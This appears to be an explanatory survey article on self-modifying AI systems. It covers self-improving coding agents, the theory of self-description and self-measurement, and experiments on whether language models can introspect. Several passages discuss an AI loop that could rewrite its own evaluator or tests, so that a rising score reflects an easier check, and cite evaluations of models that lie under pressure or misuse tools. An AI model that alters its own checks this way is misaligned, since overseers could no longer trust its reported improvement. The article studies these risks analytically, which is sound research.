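# Monitoring and steering self-modifying AI systems from within

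## What self-modification is and what counts as inside the system

A self-modifying AI system changes its own code, memory, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), procedures or standards, and the change lasts into its later operation. The clearest examples are coding agents, programs that let a large language model open files, edit them and run commands until it has finished a programming task. A coding agent is a program, so it can use the same tools to edit its own files. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that software is a practical testbed because a computer can check the results automatically.

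Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built such an agent and ran it for fifteen rounds. The underlying language models (mostly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) stayed the same, and only the code around them changed. In each round, the best version so far reads its predecessors' results, picks something to improve and writes a new version of its own code, which is the proposal. The new version then works through a set of test problems, and a formula turns its results into one number, the fitness measure. The tests and the formula together make up the evaluator. If the number is the highest yet, the new version becomes the next editor. Every version, including failures, goes into an archive that later editors can consult. This cycle of proposing, evaluating, selecting and keeping is the improvement loop.

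The formula covers more than correct answers:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300)

Cost and time are measured per problem, in dollars and seconds. Each fraction is capped at 1, and a timeout halves the result. Suppose one version solves 50% of its problems at 2 dollars and 120 seconds each, which gives 0.60. A second version that solves 60% at 5 dollars and 200 seconds each gets only about 0.51, because its higher cost and time outweigh the extra problems it solves.

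Over the fifteen rounds, which cost about $7,000, the share of problems the agent solved rose from 17% to 51% on fifty tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. It reached 47% in round nine, was down to 27% in round thirteen, and was 53% in round fourteen. The first version could only overwrite whole files, but the agent soon wrote itself tools that change just the relevant lines. Newer systems start from a much higher base. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) took an agent from 60.0% to 85.6% on sixty tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, compared with 86.7% and 88.3% for two rival methods.

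### What a system can change

An agent that notices and fixes a bug in its answer has changed the answer but not itself, so it will start its next task unchanged. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), another survey, makes this distinction between the task solution and the reusable agent. A change that the agent retains is not necessarily an improvement because, as the survey warns, it may be a mistaken generalization from one local experience.

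*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four layers where a lasting change can occur: prompts, memory and skills, weights, and the code around the model (often called the scaffold or harness). *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also includes evaluators and update procedures.

| What changes | What a change might look like |
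|---|---|
| Prompt | The agent rewrites its standing instructions after a failed task |
| Memory and skills | It stores a workaround as a routine for later tasks |
| Weights | It trains on data that it generated |
| Surrounding code | It replaces its file editor with a faster one |
| Improvement procedure | It rewrites the routine that picks the next edit |
| Standard of evaluation | It alters the tests or the formula that new versions must satisfy |

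The layer a system modifies limits how much it can improve. When Robeyns and colleagues gave their agent mathematics and science questions instead of programming tasks, edits to the code around the model did little to improve its results. One of the underlying models, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two question sets by itself, while the agent built around it averaged 76%. The researchers suspect that the added reasoning aids interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

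A list of layers is also incomplete, because two edits to the same code can differ greatly in how much of the system's behavior they affect. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, therefore sorts changes by their function. A system may change a low-level rule, which governs how it handles a class of tasks; a control rule, which governs how it selects or revises low-level rules; or the criterion by which it judges revisions. In the coding agent, a better way of searching files changes a low-level rule, a new method for choosing what to improve changes a control rule, and a new weighting of cost against accuracy would change the criterion.

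In practice the categories overlap. The coding agent uses the same file editor to solve test problems and to rewrite itself, so a better editor also speeds up the improvement work. Koch proposes telling the cases apart with a transfer test, which involves giving the system several new tasks and watching how it learns. The change was local if only the learned behaviour differs, but it reached the control rules if the system now learns differently across tasks. He places the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own improvement code, among the systems that alter their structure under selection criteria that people set from outside. He finds no uncontroversial artificial example of a system that revises its own criterion.

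### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to degrees of self-improvement

The idea is much older than any system that could attempt it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, often cited as 1966), the British mathematician Irving John Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes the passage, including Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea of a "seed AI", a system whose self-improvement increases its ability to improve itself, not just its performance at some task. In the same decade Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only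 after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) divides self-modifying software into three levels. The lowest is self-modification in a narrow sense, where software alters its code without getting better at anything. A computer virus, for example, rewrites itself to escape detection and then does what it did before. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed design, with shrinking returns. In his example, a program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20% faster on the first pass over its own code and 3% faster on the second, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. Strong, or recursive, self-improvement requires a system that "gets better at getting better" and can replace its basic approach more than once.

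In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of the strong kind. Zhang and colleagues still place virtually all current language-model systems at the weak level, and hold that no deployed system has convincingly gone beyond it. A less demanding definition of recursive self-improvement requires only that an improved version produce, or help produce, the next improvement. The coding agent meets that definition, since its best version so far does the editing. It is harder to say whether it meets Yampolskiy's, because Robeyns and colleagues measured how well each version solved tasks but did not separately measure how well it improved its successor. Gong and colleagues similarly say that whether this agent's changes count as recursive depends on their effect on later updates.

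### Where the system ends

The meanings of "self" and "from within" depend on what counts as part of the system. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, argued in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) that if a machine's rule also specifies how the machine will change, the rule itself stays the same. A real change of rule therefore has to come from outside the machine. *More on self-organisation varieties*, an essay on cybernetics, quotes his solution, which is to couple the machine S to another machine x, so that "the part S can be self-organizing within the whole S+x". Koch applies similar reasoning to AI. A model trained by an outside program does not modify itself, but the training counts as self-modification if the system includes that program.

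The narrowest useful boundary for the coding agent includes only its prompts, tools, memory and orchestration code. Proposing a change is then internal, while judging the change is external. The language model is also external, since the agent reaches it over a paid connection and cannot alter it. However, two of the four benchmarks in the main run, one on file editing and one on finding definitions in a codebase, were inside the agent's own codebase, so the evaluator is partly inside this boundary and partly outside it.

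If the system's boundary includes the evaluator and the archive, the system can compare its versions and return to an older one without help. But the evaluator is then less independent, because the loop might change it, and a rising score could mean either a better agent or an easier test. Determining which requires an external anchor, which is evidence the loop cannot rewrite, such as human judgements it has no access to or tests it cannot edit.

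The widest commonly discussed boundary encloses a whole AI laboratory, including its researchers, training runs and release decisions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites an essay in which Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing research problems remained a bottleneck. With this boundary, human review is inside the system, and users, other laboratories and regulators are outside it. Yampolskiy calls improvement by mixed teams of people and machines "indirect" recursive improvement, though he doubted that the research of his day qualified, because the scientists themselves were not becoming smarter.

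Koch's warning matters most at this end of the scale. Widening the boundary changes what one is talking about, and gives the smaller system inside no new powers. A laboratory may truthfully report that its development process catches its own mistakes when the people in it do all the catching. In their survey of 1,250 papers Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the work keeps people in a supervisory position, where software generates the improvement signal and humans audit the outcome. Loops that validate and apply their own changes with no human review are rare in the published literature, and the most consequential kind, in their view, is a system that rewrites its own definition of "better". (What laboratories do not publish, the survey could not count.)

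### Knowing, judging and acting

Once the boundary is in place, asking whether the system can monitor and steer itself still combines three questions: whether it can know its own state, whether it can tell if a change was an improvement, and whether it can act on what it knows. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) similarly separates monitoring from evaluation, and both from control (changing what the system does now) and adaptation (carrying the consequences into later behaviour).

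A real system can have some of these abilities without the others. Robeyns and colleagues' agent includes an overseer, a language model that by default reads a record of the agent's activity every thirty seconds and can send the agent a note or cancel its work. The overseer can detect that the agent is stuck in a loop and stop it, but cannot determine whether last week's edit made the agent better. The benchmark can provide evidence of improvement, but a score alone doesn't show which part of the edit helped.

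Control can also exist without knowledge. Gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, adjusts millions of weights without needing to represent what they do. Koch calls such modification blind. His example of knowledge without control is a person with a complete map of their own brain's connections, who would have no way to alter a particular synapse. A system steers itself knowingly only if its picture of itself helps cause the change, however accurate that picture is.

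### Why the score may be missing or misleading

Changes are hard to judge partly because their effects can be delayed. An edit that makes the code easier to modify may do nothing for today's score but help every later version, while a high-scoring version may turn out to be a dead end. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) credits work on an earlier system with the observation that an agent's current benchmark performance does not always match its potential for further self-improvement. Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas shaped later ones, so a run that began by fixating on something unpromising, such as caching open files, often went on to produce weaker suggestions.

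Tests also sample very little of what an agent might do. Running ten candidates on fifty tasks takes five hundred runs, so selection usually rests on a small set of tasks, and picking the highest of several noisy scores favors versions that got lucky. If fifteen equally good versions each had an even chance of solving each of fifty problems, the best would still score around 62%. Real scores on a fixed set vary less than this, because some problems are nearly always solved and others almost never. This much luck cannot explain a rise from 17% to 53%, but it could easily explain why one late version scored 53% and the next 51%. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, guard against the problem by using 48 programming problems to steer the search and reporting the winner's result on 100 others.

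Adding more problems of the same kind would not make a benchmark less narrow. Robeyns and colleagues concede that the coding agent's tool for finding definitions worked well perhaps because the benchmarks were mostly in Python. They add that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing, which would matter less without the five-minute limit. Ren and colleagues do not use task scores for selection. Their loop inspects the code, combines compatible changes, and checks only that the resulting program is sound and runs. They still needed a benchmark afterwards to find out that the agent had improved.

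Finally, the task changes as the system does. A fixed set of problems stops being informative once an agent solves nearly all of it, and an agent with new abilities will face work that nobody wrote tests for. Broad systems also improve unevenly, which, as Yampolskiy notes, makes it hard to claim that a new version is better at all. In its fourth round, the coding agent rose from 22% to 38% on software issues but fell from 64% to 54% on competition-style programming. Whether that was progress depends on how much each kind of work matters, which the scores don't measure. In Chen and colleagues' definition of self-improvement, "better" always means better according to some evaluator. They concede that their classification takes the criterion as given and does not track whether it is still the right one.

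## How complete a model of itself a system can hold

To judge a change to itself, a system needs some description of what it is changing. That description can be complete, although this seems to require an infinite regress: a machine's full plan of itself is part of the machine, so it would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way around this regress in the late 1940s, while working out how a machine could build a copy of itself. The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved the general result behind it in 1938.

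### Self-description without an endless regress

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among a practically unlimited supply of simple parts. Its constructor, A, can assemble anything that a blueprint describes. Its copier, B, duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and its controller, C, controls when A and B run. The machine also carries a tape with a blueprint of A, B and C. When the machine reproduces, C starts B, which makes two copies of the blueprint. A then uses up one copy in building a new A, B and C from loose parts, and C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

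The machine uses the blueprint on its tape in two ways. Part A follows it as instructions, and part B copies it as a string of marks. The blueprint therefore doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress.

The design also allows evolution. Suppose the machine has an extra component, D, which the blueprint also covers. A random error in the instructions for A, B or C will tend to leave the offspring sterile, but an error in the instructions for D passes to later generations as a new trait, and some of those traits will be useful. As Zhang and colleagues recount, von Neumann thought there was a minimum size below which "complication is degenerative", meaning that each machine can only build something simpler than itself. Above that size, machines can build their equals or superiors. By complication he meant how much a machine can do, but he never gave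 a way to measure it. The ability to copy itself is not enough to place a machine above that size. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton devised loops of cells on a simulated grid that copy themselves. They have no universal constructor, which makes them far simpler than von Neumann's machine but also means they can build little except more loops.

The double use of a blueprint works in software too. This line of Python prints exactly itself:

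```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The text between the outer quotation marks is the blueprint. The final instruction inserts a quoted copy of that text at the slot marked %r, so the text is both the template and the material that fills it. The doubled percent sign comes out as a single one. Programmers call such a program a quine.

Kleene's second recursion theorem covers much more than printing. Number all possible programs, and write φ_e for the function that program number e computes, that is, the output it gives for each input. Let f be any computable procedure that takes the number of a program, always finishes, and returns the number of a program. Then there is a program e such that

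φ_e ≃ φ_{f(e)}

where ≃ means that the two programs behave alike on every input. In words, whatever rewriting procedure one chooses, some program behaves exactly as its own rewritten version does. If f turns x into a program that prints x, then e is a quine. If f turns x into a program that prints the length of x, then e prints its own length.

To prove this, for any program u, let d(u) be a program that runs u on u's own number and then runs the program that u outputs. Writing down d(u) doesn't require running u, so d always finishes. Now let v be a program that computes f(d(x)) for any input x, and let e be d(v). Running e runs v on v's own number, which gives f(d(v)), or f(e), and then runs that program. So e does whatever f(e) does.

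An automatic improver that always finishes rewriting the program it is given must leave at least one program's outputs unchanged, although it may make that program faster.

### A program that simulates and rewrites itself

Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a self-improving program out of three procedures. The simulator f_T takes source code x, runs it for at most T steps and records a trace of what happened. The evaluator V turns the trace into a verdict, such as a score. The modifier M takes the verdict and the original code and produces new code. Chained together they make one procedure, M ∘ V ∘ f_T, and the recursion theorem then supplies a program ω with

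φ_ω ≃ φ_{M∘V∘f_T(ω)}

If this equation is read literally, ω already behaves exactly like its own improved version, because the right-hand side is the behavior of the modified code. Nothing would have improved, which isn't quite the intended result. The easy fix is to apply the theorem to a procedure that turns x into a program that outputs M(V(f_T(x))). Running ω then outputs its modified source code, which is how the paper's appendix defines the loop. The machine runs the new code, which produces another successor, and so on.

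Each program in this sequence consists of a body and a description of the body. The body holds the simulator and controller, the settings (which include V, M and T) and some free space. Whenever M edits the body, it also regenerates the description to match. Replacing the simulator and controller takes more care, because they carry out the replacement themselves. The program first writes the new ones into free space as inactive data, then changes the setting that determines where execution starts, and overwrites the old ones only after the new ones are running.

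Zhang and colleagues prove that, with this arrangement, the program can eventually turn itself into any source code. This doesn't show that the program will improve, because the proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything, and the reachable programs include all the bad ones.

T has to be finite because the recursion theorem only applies to procedures that always finish. Some programs run forever, and an unlimited simulation of one of them would run forever as well, so V would never receive a trace to judge. T need not be a fixed number. The program can work it out as it goes, provided that the simulation is certain to stop. The price is that a fault that first shows up at step T + 1 is invisible to the evaluator. (Even with unlimited time, no general procedure could decide whether an arbitrary rewrite is an improvement.)

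A program that holds a complete model of itself can't look ahead to see what it is about to do by simulating itself step by step on the same machine, because simulating one step takes at least one step, and usually many more. If it takes ten, then after a million steps the simulated copy has reached about step 100,000. That copy is simulating another copy, which has reached about step 10,000, and the copy inside that one is at about step 1,000.

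By definition, ω starts by reading its own code and simulating itself for T steps, and only then evaluates and rewrites. The simulated copy starts the same way, and its own T-step simulation takes at least T steps, so the trace ends before the copy has evaluated anything. Raising T doesn't help, because it also lengthens the copy's simulation. V therefore receives a trace of the program starting to examine itself, but never of how it evaluates or rewrites. A designer could get a more useful trace by simulating only the task-solving part on stored problems, much as a benchmark does, but that simulation would no longer cover the whole program.

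Prediction is still possible when there is a shortcut. A program about to add up the numbers from one to a million can instead get the answer from a formula. But no shortcut works for every program. If a program waits for a prediction of its next yes-or-no answer and then gives the opposite, the prediction will always be wrong.

### The introspection threshold conjecture

Zhang and colleagues propose that simulating one's own operation does for self-improvement what self-reproduction did for von Neumann's machines. They call this ability introspection, using the word in a sense that demands much more than access to some of one's internal states. Their introspection threshold conjecture, which applies only to the formal model, holds that a program "can sustain recursive self-modification only if its initial self-improving unit" has the architecture just described. They add that this architecture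 does not guarantee rising performance, which also depends on the evaluator, the modifier and the objective.

They also state a much bolder informal version, in which AI systems below a critical level of self-modeling accumulate errors or stall, and those at or above it make genuine gains in each round. None of their theorems proves this.

What they do prove concerns "complete directed self-modification". A system has this ability if it can write any chosen content into any chosen region of its own source, leave the rest alone, and still have the same ability afterwards. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

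- Self-containment: nobody outside supplies the system with any of its own source code.
- Directedness: the system itself computes each change, using its current source and whatever inputs it receives.

Both allow rewards from outside, so a human judge could decide which versions survive. Under these assumptions, any finite system with the ability must contain a body, a description of the whole body, and an interpreter that expands the description.

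To make an edit that changes nothing, a self-modifying system has to output its entire source. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system must generate the copy from a description, as a quine does.

The first step is the weak one, because it holds only if every modification outputs a complete new program. Software can also edit itself in place. For example, the line-editing tools that Robeyns and colleagues' coding agent wrote for itself change part of a file without needing a copy of the rest. The theorem therefore covers only one way of organizing self-modification.

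The argument for the directedness assumption also has a problem. Zhang and colleagues exclude blind changes, such as random mutations, arguing that these belong to von Neumann's degenerative regime. This seems inconsistent with component D, where random errors in the blueprint lead over many generations to more capable machines. Blind change may be slow and wasteful, but it is known to produce improvements when something selects among the results.

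### When an operator supplies the code

Zhang and colleagues accept that a system needs no internal description if an operator gives it a copy of its own source code. But they argue that such a system isn't autonomous, because it depends on outside help.

This reply preserves the theorem, but I think it greatly weakens the claim of necessity, because handing over the code is so easy.

A coding agent opens its own source files the way it opens any other file. It needs help locating them only once, because each version can save its successor's code in the same place. If "autonomous" merely means having no outside source of one's own code, the claim that an autonomous system must have an internal source is almost true by definition.

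Whether a system meets the threshold also depends on where one draws its boundary. Even the formal program needs a machine to run on, and Zhang and colleagues note that a designer has to decide how much to leave to the interpreter or operating system. If the disk counts as part of the coding agent, the agent has a complete description of the code around its language model, because the source files are the description and the Python installation is the interpreter. If the disk counts as outside the agent, the agent falls below the threshold, even though its abilities are the same.

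We can still make the weaker claim that any process computing a targeted edit needs an adequate description of the part it edits, wherever that description comes from. Having that description does not guarantee that a system understands it. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) points out that a system given one of its own programs cannot, in general, determine what that program does with every input. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation.

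Zhang and colleagues argue that lasting self-improvement needs a functional self-model, which represents how the system processes inputs, makes mistakes and responds to modification. But their necessity theorem shows only that the system needs access to its program's text. That access isn't enough for a functional self-model, since a quine has perfect access to its own text but can't predict anything.

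### From the formal model to language models

Zhang and colleagues judge from the architecture of current language models that they fall short of the threshold, a conclusion that Kleene's theorem alone does not imply. They find no evidence that any current model meets the formal condition, and the experiments they review point to fragmentary self-knowledge at most.

One reason they give is that a self-description of the model would have to cover its weights, which are far too numerous for the model to read. At one token (a word or piece of a word) per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would fill a context window of a million tokens 70,000 times over. The recursion theorem applies directly to the code around the model, which is ordinary software, but an agent that rewrites this code usually leaves the model itself unchanged. Another reason they give is that a single pass through a transformer,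 the standard design for language models, allows only a limited amount of sequential computation. Writing out intermediate steps extends this, but the model is then working on its own text rather than simulating its weights.

A computer stores each weight as a finite string of bits, so a program with access to the weight file could copy it exactly and produce a perfect description of the entire system, even if no part of the system understood what the weights do. This makes their other argument less convincing, which is that a model's description of itself could only be approximate because weights are numerical, with errors building up over repeated cycles. Predicting what happens when some of the weights change is harder than describing them.

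The record of stalled self-improvement does not settle the matter either. Zhang and colleagues cite systems that stop improving after a few rounds, as one would expect if their self-models were too crude. But they also cite evidence that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and a weak evaluator would produce the same stall. They concede that model collapse, the degradation that occurs when models train on the output of earlier models, would affect even a system with a theoretically perfect self-model. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to vary the quality of the self-model while holding the evaluator, training data and computing budget fixed, and see whether progress breaks down below some level of quality. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether any such threshold would be sharp or gradual.

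### Limits on measuring oneself

A program can read its own source code without changing it, but reading its state while it runs changes that state, which includes everything in its memory and its current place in the code. Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they evolve deterministically.

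Mayburov (2008) explains in *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* that an observer inside a classical system has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, than the whole system. At least two different states of the system therefore always leave the observer in the same state, and it cannot tell them apart. For example, a 10-bit monitor inside a 12-bit system has 1,024 possible states while the system has 4,096, so each monitor state corresponds to four system states on average.

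A system can contain a complete description of its own program, as a quine does. Breuer's theorem covers only present states of the whole system, so it does not rule out exact knowledge of a past state or of a selected part. For example, a computer can pause a program, save the program's memory to disk and examine the copy, as long as the disk lies outside the part it saved. The theorem does imply that a component monitoring the rest of an agent will miss some differences in the agent's state at any given moment, though those differences may not matter.

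Extra memory would not remove every limit of this kind. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2005) showed that an observer has some properties it cannot observe perfectly, even though each has a definite yes-or-no answer. He used a diagonal argument, which assumes an ability and derives a contradiction by applying it to itself. The argument centers on whether the observer is itself a perfect observer of something. A perfect observer must give the right answer whatever state the observed system is in, so a monitor that is right 99% of the time doesn't qualify, though it could still be very useful.

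Fields and colleagues draw the most sweeping conclusion, that self-models are at best heuristic and that systems cannot, in general, test their own. In their model, one part of a system learns about another through a measuring device, and building the device takes more bits than the device can read. The system therefore can't determine its own size or its complete input-output behavior, and a supervising layer on top would have the same limits. A system can still test individual predictions about itself, for example by attempting a task it predicts it will fail, but no finite number of such tests can establish its complete behavior.

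### How much of a model control requires

These limits would matter little if a system could steer itself well with a rough self-model or none. The usual argument that it can't is the good regulator theorem, from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System."

Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than the title of their paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", suggests. In their sense, a regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible (technically, if it minimizes the outcome's entropy). For example, a building's regulator might heat, cool or do nothing on cold, mild and hot days, with the indoor temperature as the outcome. If it sometimes responds to the same kind of day in two ways that lead to different temperatures, it could make the temperature more predictable by settling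 on one of them. If both responses lead to the same temperature, one is unnecessary. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always respond to a given state in the same way, and this fixed mapping from states to responses is the "model". It can group together states that call for the same response. A table with three lines (cold, heat; mild, do nothing; hot, cool) would qualify.

The theorem does not prove that an effective controller must have an explicit internal representation of whatever it controls, or that a self-improving system must have one of itself, although people often cite it for both claims. The table has no representation of how heat moves through a building, and the theorem treats the regulator and the thing it regulates as separate. The theorem also applies only to the best possible regulators, and blind methods such as gradient descent can still improve a system.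 Predictability is also a poor measure of quality, since a heating system that holds every room at exactly 50 °C has a perfectly predictable outcome.

Williams made a stronger claim in 2025, that an AI system that keeps encountering new concepts will eventually stop acting as people intend unless it has an explicit functional model of intelligence. Such a model is a specific set of internal functions for evaluating and correcting the system's own reasoning. To support this claim, Williams would have to define those functions without building success into the definition, then show that every system without them eventually fails, even if people keep correcting it from outside. Because a three-line table satisfies the good regulator theorem, the theorem doesn't prove that a system needs these functions.

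## What language models can report about their own states and changes

A language model that falls short of the threshold in the introspection threshold conjecture could still report some facts about itself that might help show what a modification did. It is hard to tell whether these reports depend on the model's internal state, because its training data include many people describing their thoughts, and the model can imitate them without any access to its own workings.

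Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for an introspective report:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description causally depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training data did so is accurate, but the report isn't grounded.
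- Internality: the influence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written. A model that notices it keeps mentioning the sea, and concludes that something is making it think of the sea, fails this criterion.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its own state before reporting it. If a researcher pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" only because that has become the likeliest next word.

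Lindsey concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a simpler causal test. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues object that a model could pass by rereading its own transcript, which anyone else could do. They require the process behind the report to be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. This stricter standard is the useful one for monitoring, because a report that an outsider could work out from the logs adds no information.

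### Concept injection

To test grounding, a researcher has to change the model's internal state and see whether the report changes with it. Lindsey's method, concept injection, changes the state by editing the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text.

The experimenter first needs an activation pattern that represents a known concept, such as bread. He records the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activations for the same request with other words. The difference is a vector that roughly represents bread. He then gives the model a prompt explaining that researchers may inject thoughts into its network, and asks whether it detects one. While the model reads the question and responds, he adds a multiple of the bread vector at one layer. In control runs, he uses the same prompt but adds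 no vector.

The visible text is identical in both conditions, so the model can't get the answer from it. A run counts as a success only if the model names the concept correctly and says that it notices something before it has written the word. If it wrote the word first, it might have inferred the concept from its own output.

Lindsey ran this test with fifty concepts on nine versions of Anthropic's Claude. The best performers, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. None of the nine raised a false alarm in 100 control runs, although zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and strong ones produced garbled text or answers entirely about the concept. In one run where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

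Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no rise in yes answers, which suggests that injection does not simply make a model more inclined to say yes. The prompt mattered a great deal, however. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 runs suggested that it had recognized the injection. A self-modifying system would often not be told what kind of change to look for either.

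Another of his experiments shows that a report can be grounded and still mislead. He forced a model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally called the word an accident. If he injected the bread vector into the activations before the forced word, the model more often claimed it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. The model was evidently consulting its earlier activations, as one would want, but he had altered them.

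### How an injection becomes an answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that detect an injected concept, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. When asked whether it detects an injection, the model answers "no" by default, and what they call gate features maintain that answer. Other features, in layers soon after the injection, respond to it and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes". Naming the concept depends on largely separate machinery in later layers, so a model can detect an injection without being able to name the concept.

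Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, eliminated the need for a judge to interpret free-form answers. Their prompt contains ten labelled words. They inject a concept at one of these words or at none, and the model must give that word's label or answer "none". They read the choice from the model's first output position, before it has written anything.

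| Model | Correct position when injected | Correct "none" when not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be correct 10% of the time. Some of the results included in the averages were poor. With digit labels in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of runs without an injection. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in a preliminary round, so the figures would be lower for concepts in general.

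The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In each model, 32 "gate heads" influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it reports. To separate the two roles, they combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The answer matched the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of runs and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

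When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal values, the models mostly stopped reporting positions, even though the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore contain information about a change without using it in its answer. The size of a change also did not determine whether the model reported it. The concepts that models located well differed from the others more in how well the gate heads were set up to detect the change in their inputs than in how large that change was.

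*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) shows the same gap more starkly. None of eight open models did better than chance when asked whether someone had altered their computation, but a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activations, was right 75% to 95.8% of the time. These results may differ from those of the other two studies partly because Macar and colleagues used the layer and strength that worked best for Gemma, and Zou and colleagues selected the concepts. For anyone with access to the activations and some labelled examples, reading the activations directly looks like a better way to monitor a model than asking it.

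### Noticing something odd

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same runs. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates the two claims by adding runs in which the prompt alone pushes the model towards a concept, without anyone altering the activations. Four open models often classified these runs as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish prompting from injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies in general. The researchers couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models, whose activations are accessible only inside Anthropic.

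Zou and colleagues reject the view that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. On Lindsey's criteria, noticing an internally caused change counts as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues also require the model to have a representation about its other representations. They point out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold would reliably detect injections without monitoring anything as a representation.

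A language model's general report that something is wrong could be useful even if the model doesn't understand the cause. But if strange prompts also trigger these reports, a developer can't tell from the report alone whether the cause was the last modification or a user's prompt.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. The labels measured how strongly a model's stored knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, persisted when a text contradicted it. Llama 3 70B had predicted one set of these labels with 46% accuracy, and Gemma 3 27B with 48%. Simple classifiers that received only the initial representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% and 57%, respectively. Success at the task is therefore not evidence that a model has knowledge of its own internal states.

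### Predicting one's own behaviour

Testing whether a model can predict its own behaviour is more practical, because developers usually care more about what a model will do than about its activations. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own hypothetical answers. Each model predicted itself better than other models trained on the same data could, and its predictions changed when the researchers changed its behaviour. A model might do this by silently working out its answer and then describing it. That would be real but narrow access to its own states, because it would not reveal why the model arrived at that answer.

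Song and colleagues (2025) tested what models know about their own knowledge of language and found no evidence that they have privileged access to it. Models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, and by Lindsey's summary, a model predicted itself no better than one would expect given that it is the model most similar to itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies and acquire it through ordinary training.

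*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured models on nine evaluations of behaviour, such as whether a model gives in to pushback, misuses a tool or lies under pressure, and asked each model to predict its own rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The pattern was not detectably different for frontier models. The models seem passable at predicting how AI assistants behave in general but poor at predicting how they themselves differ from that, and a developer comparing two versions of the same assistant needs to know those differences.

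### Reports about ordinary states

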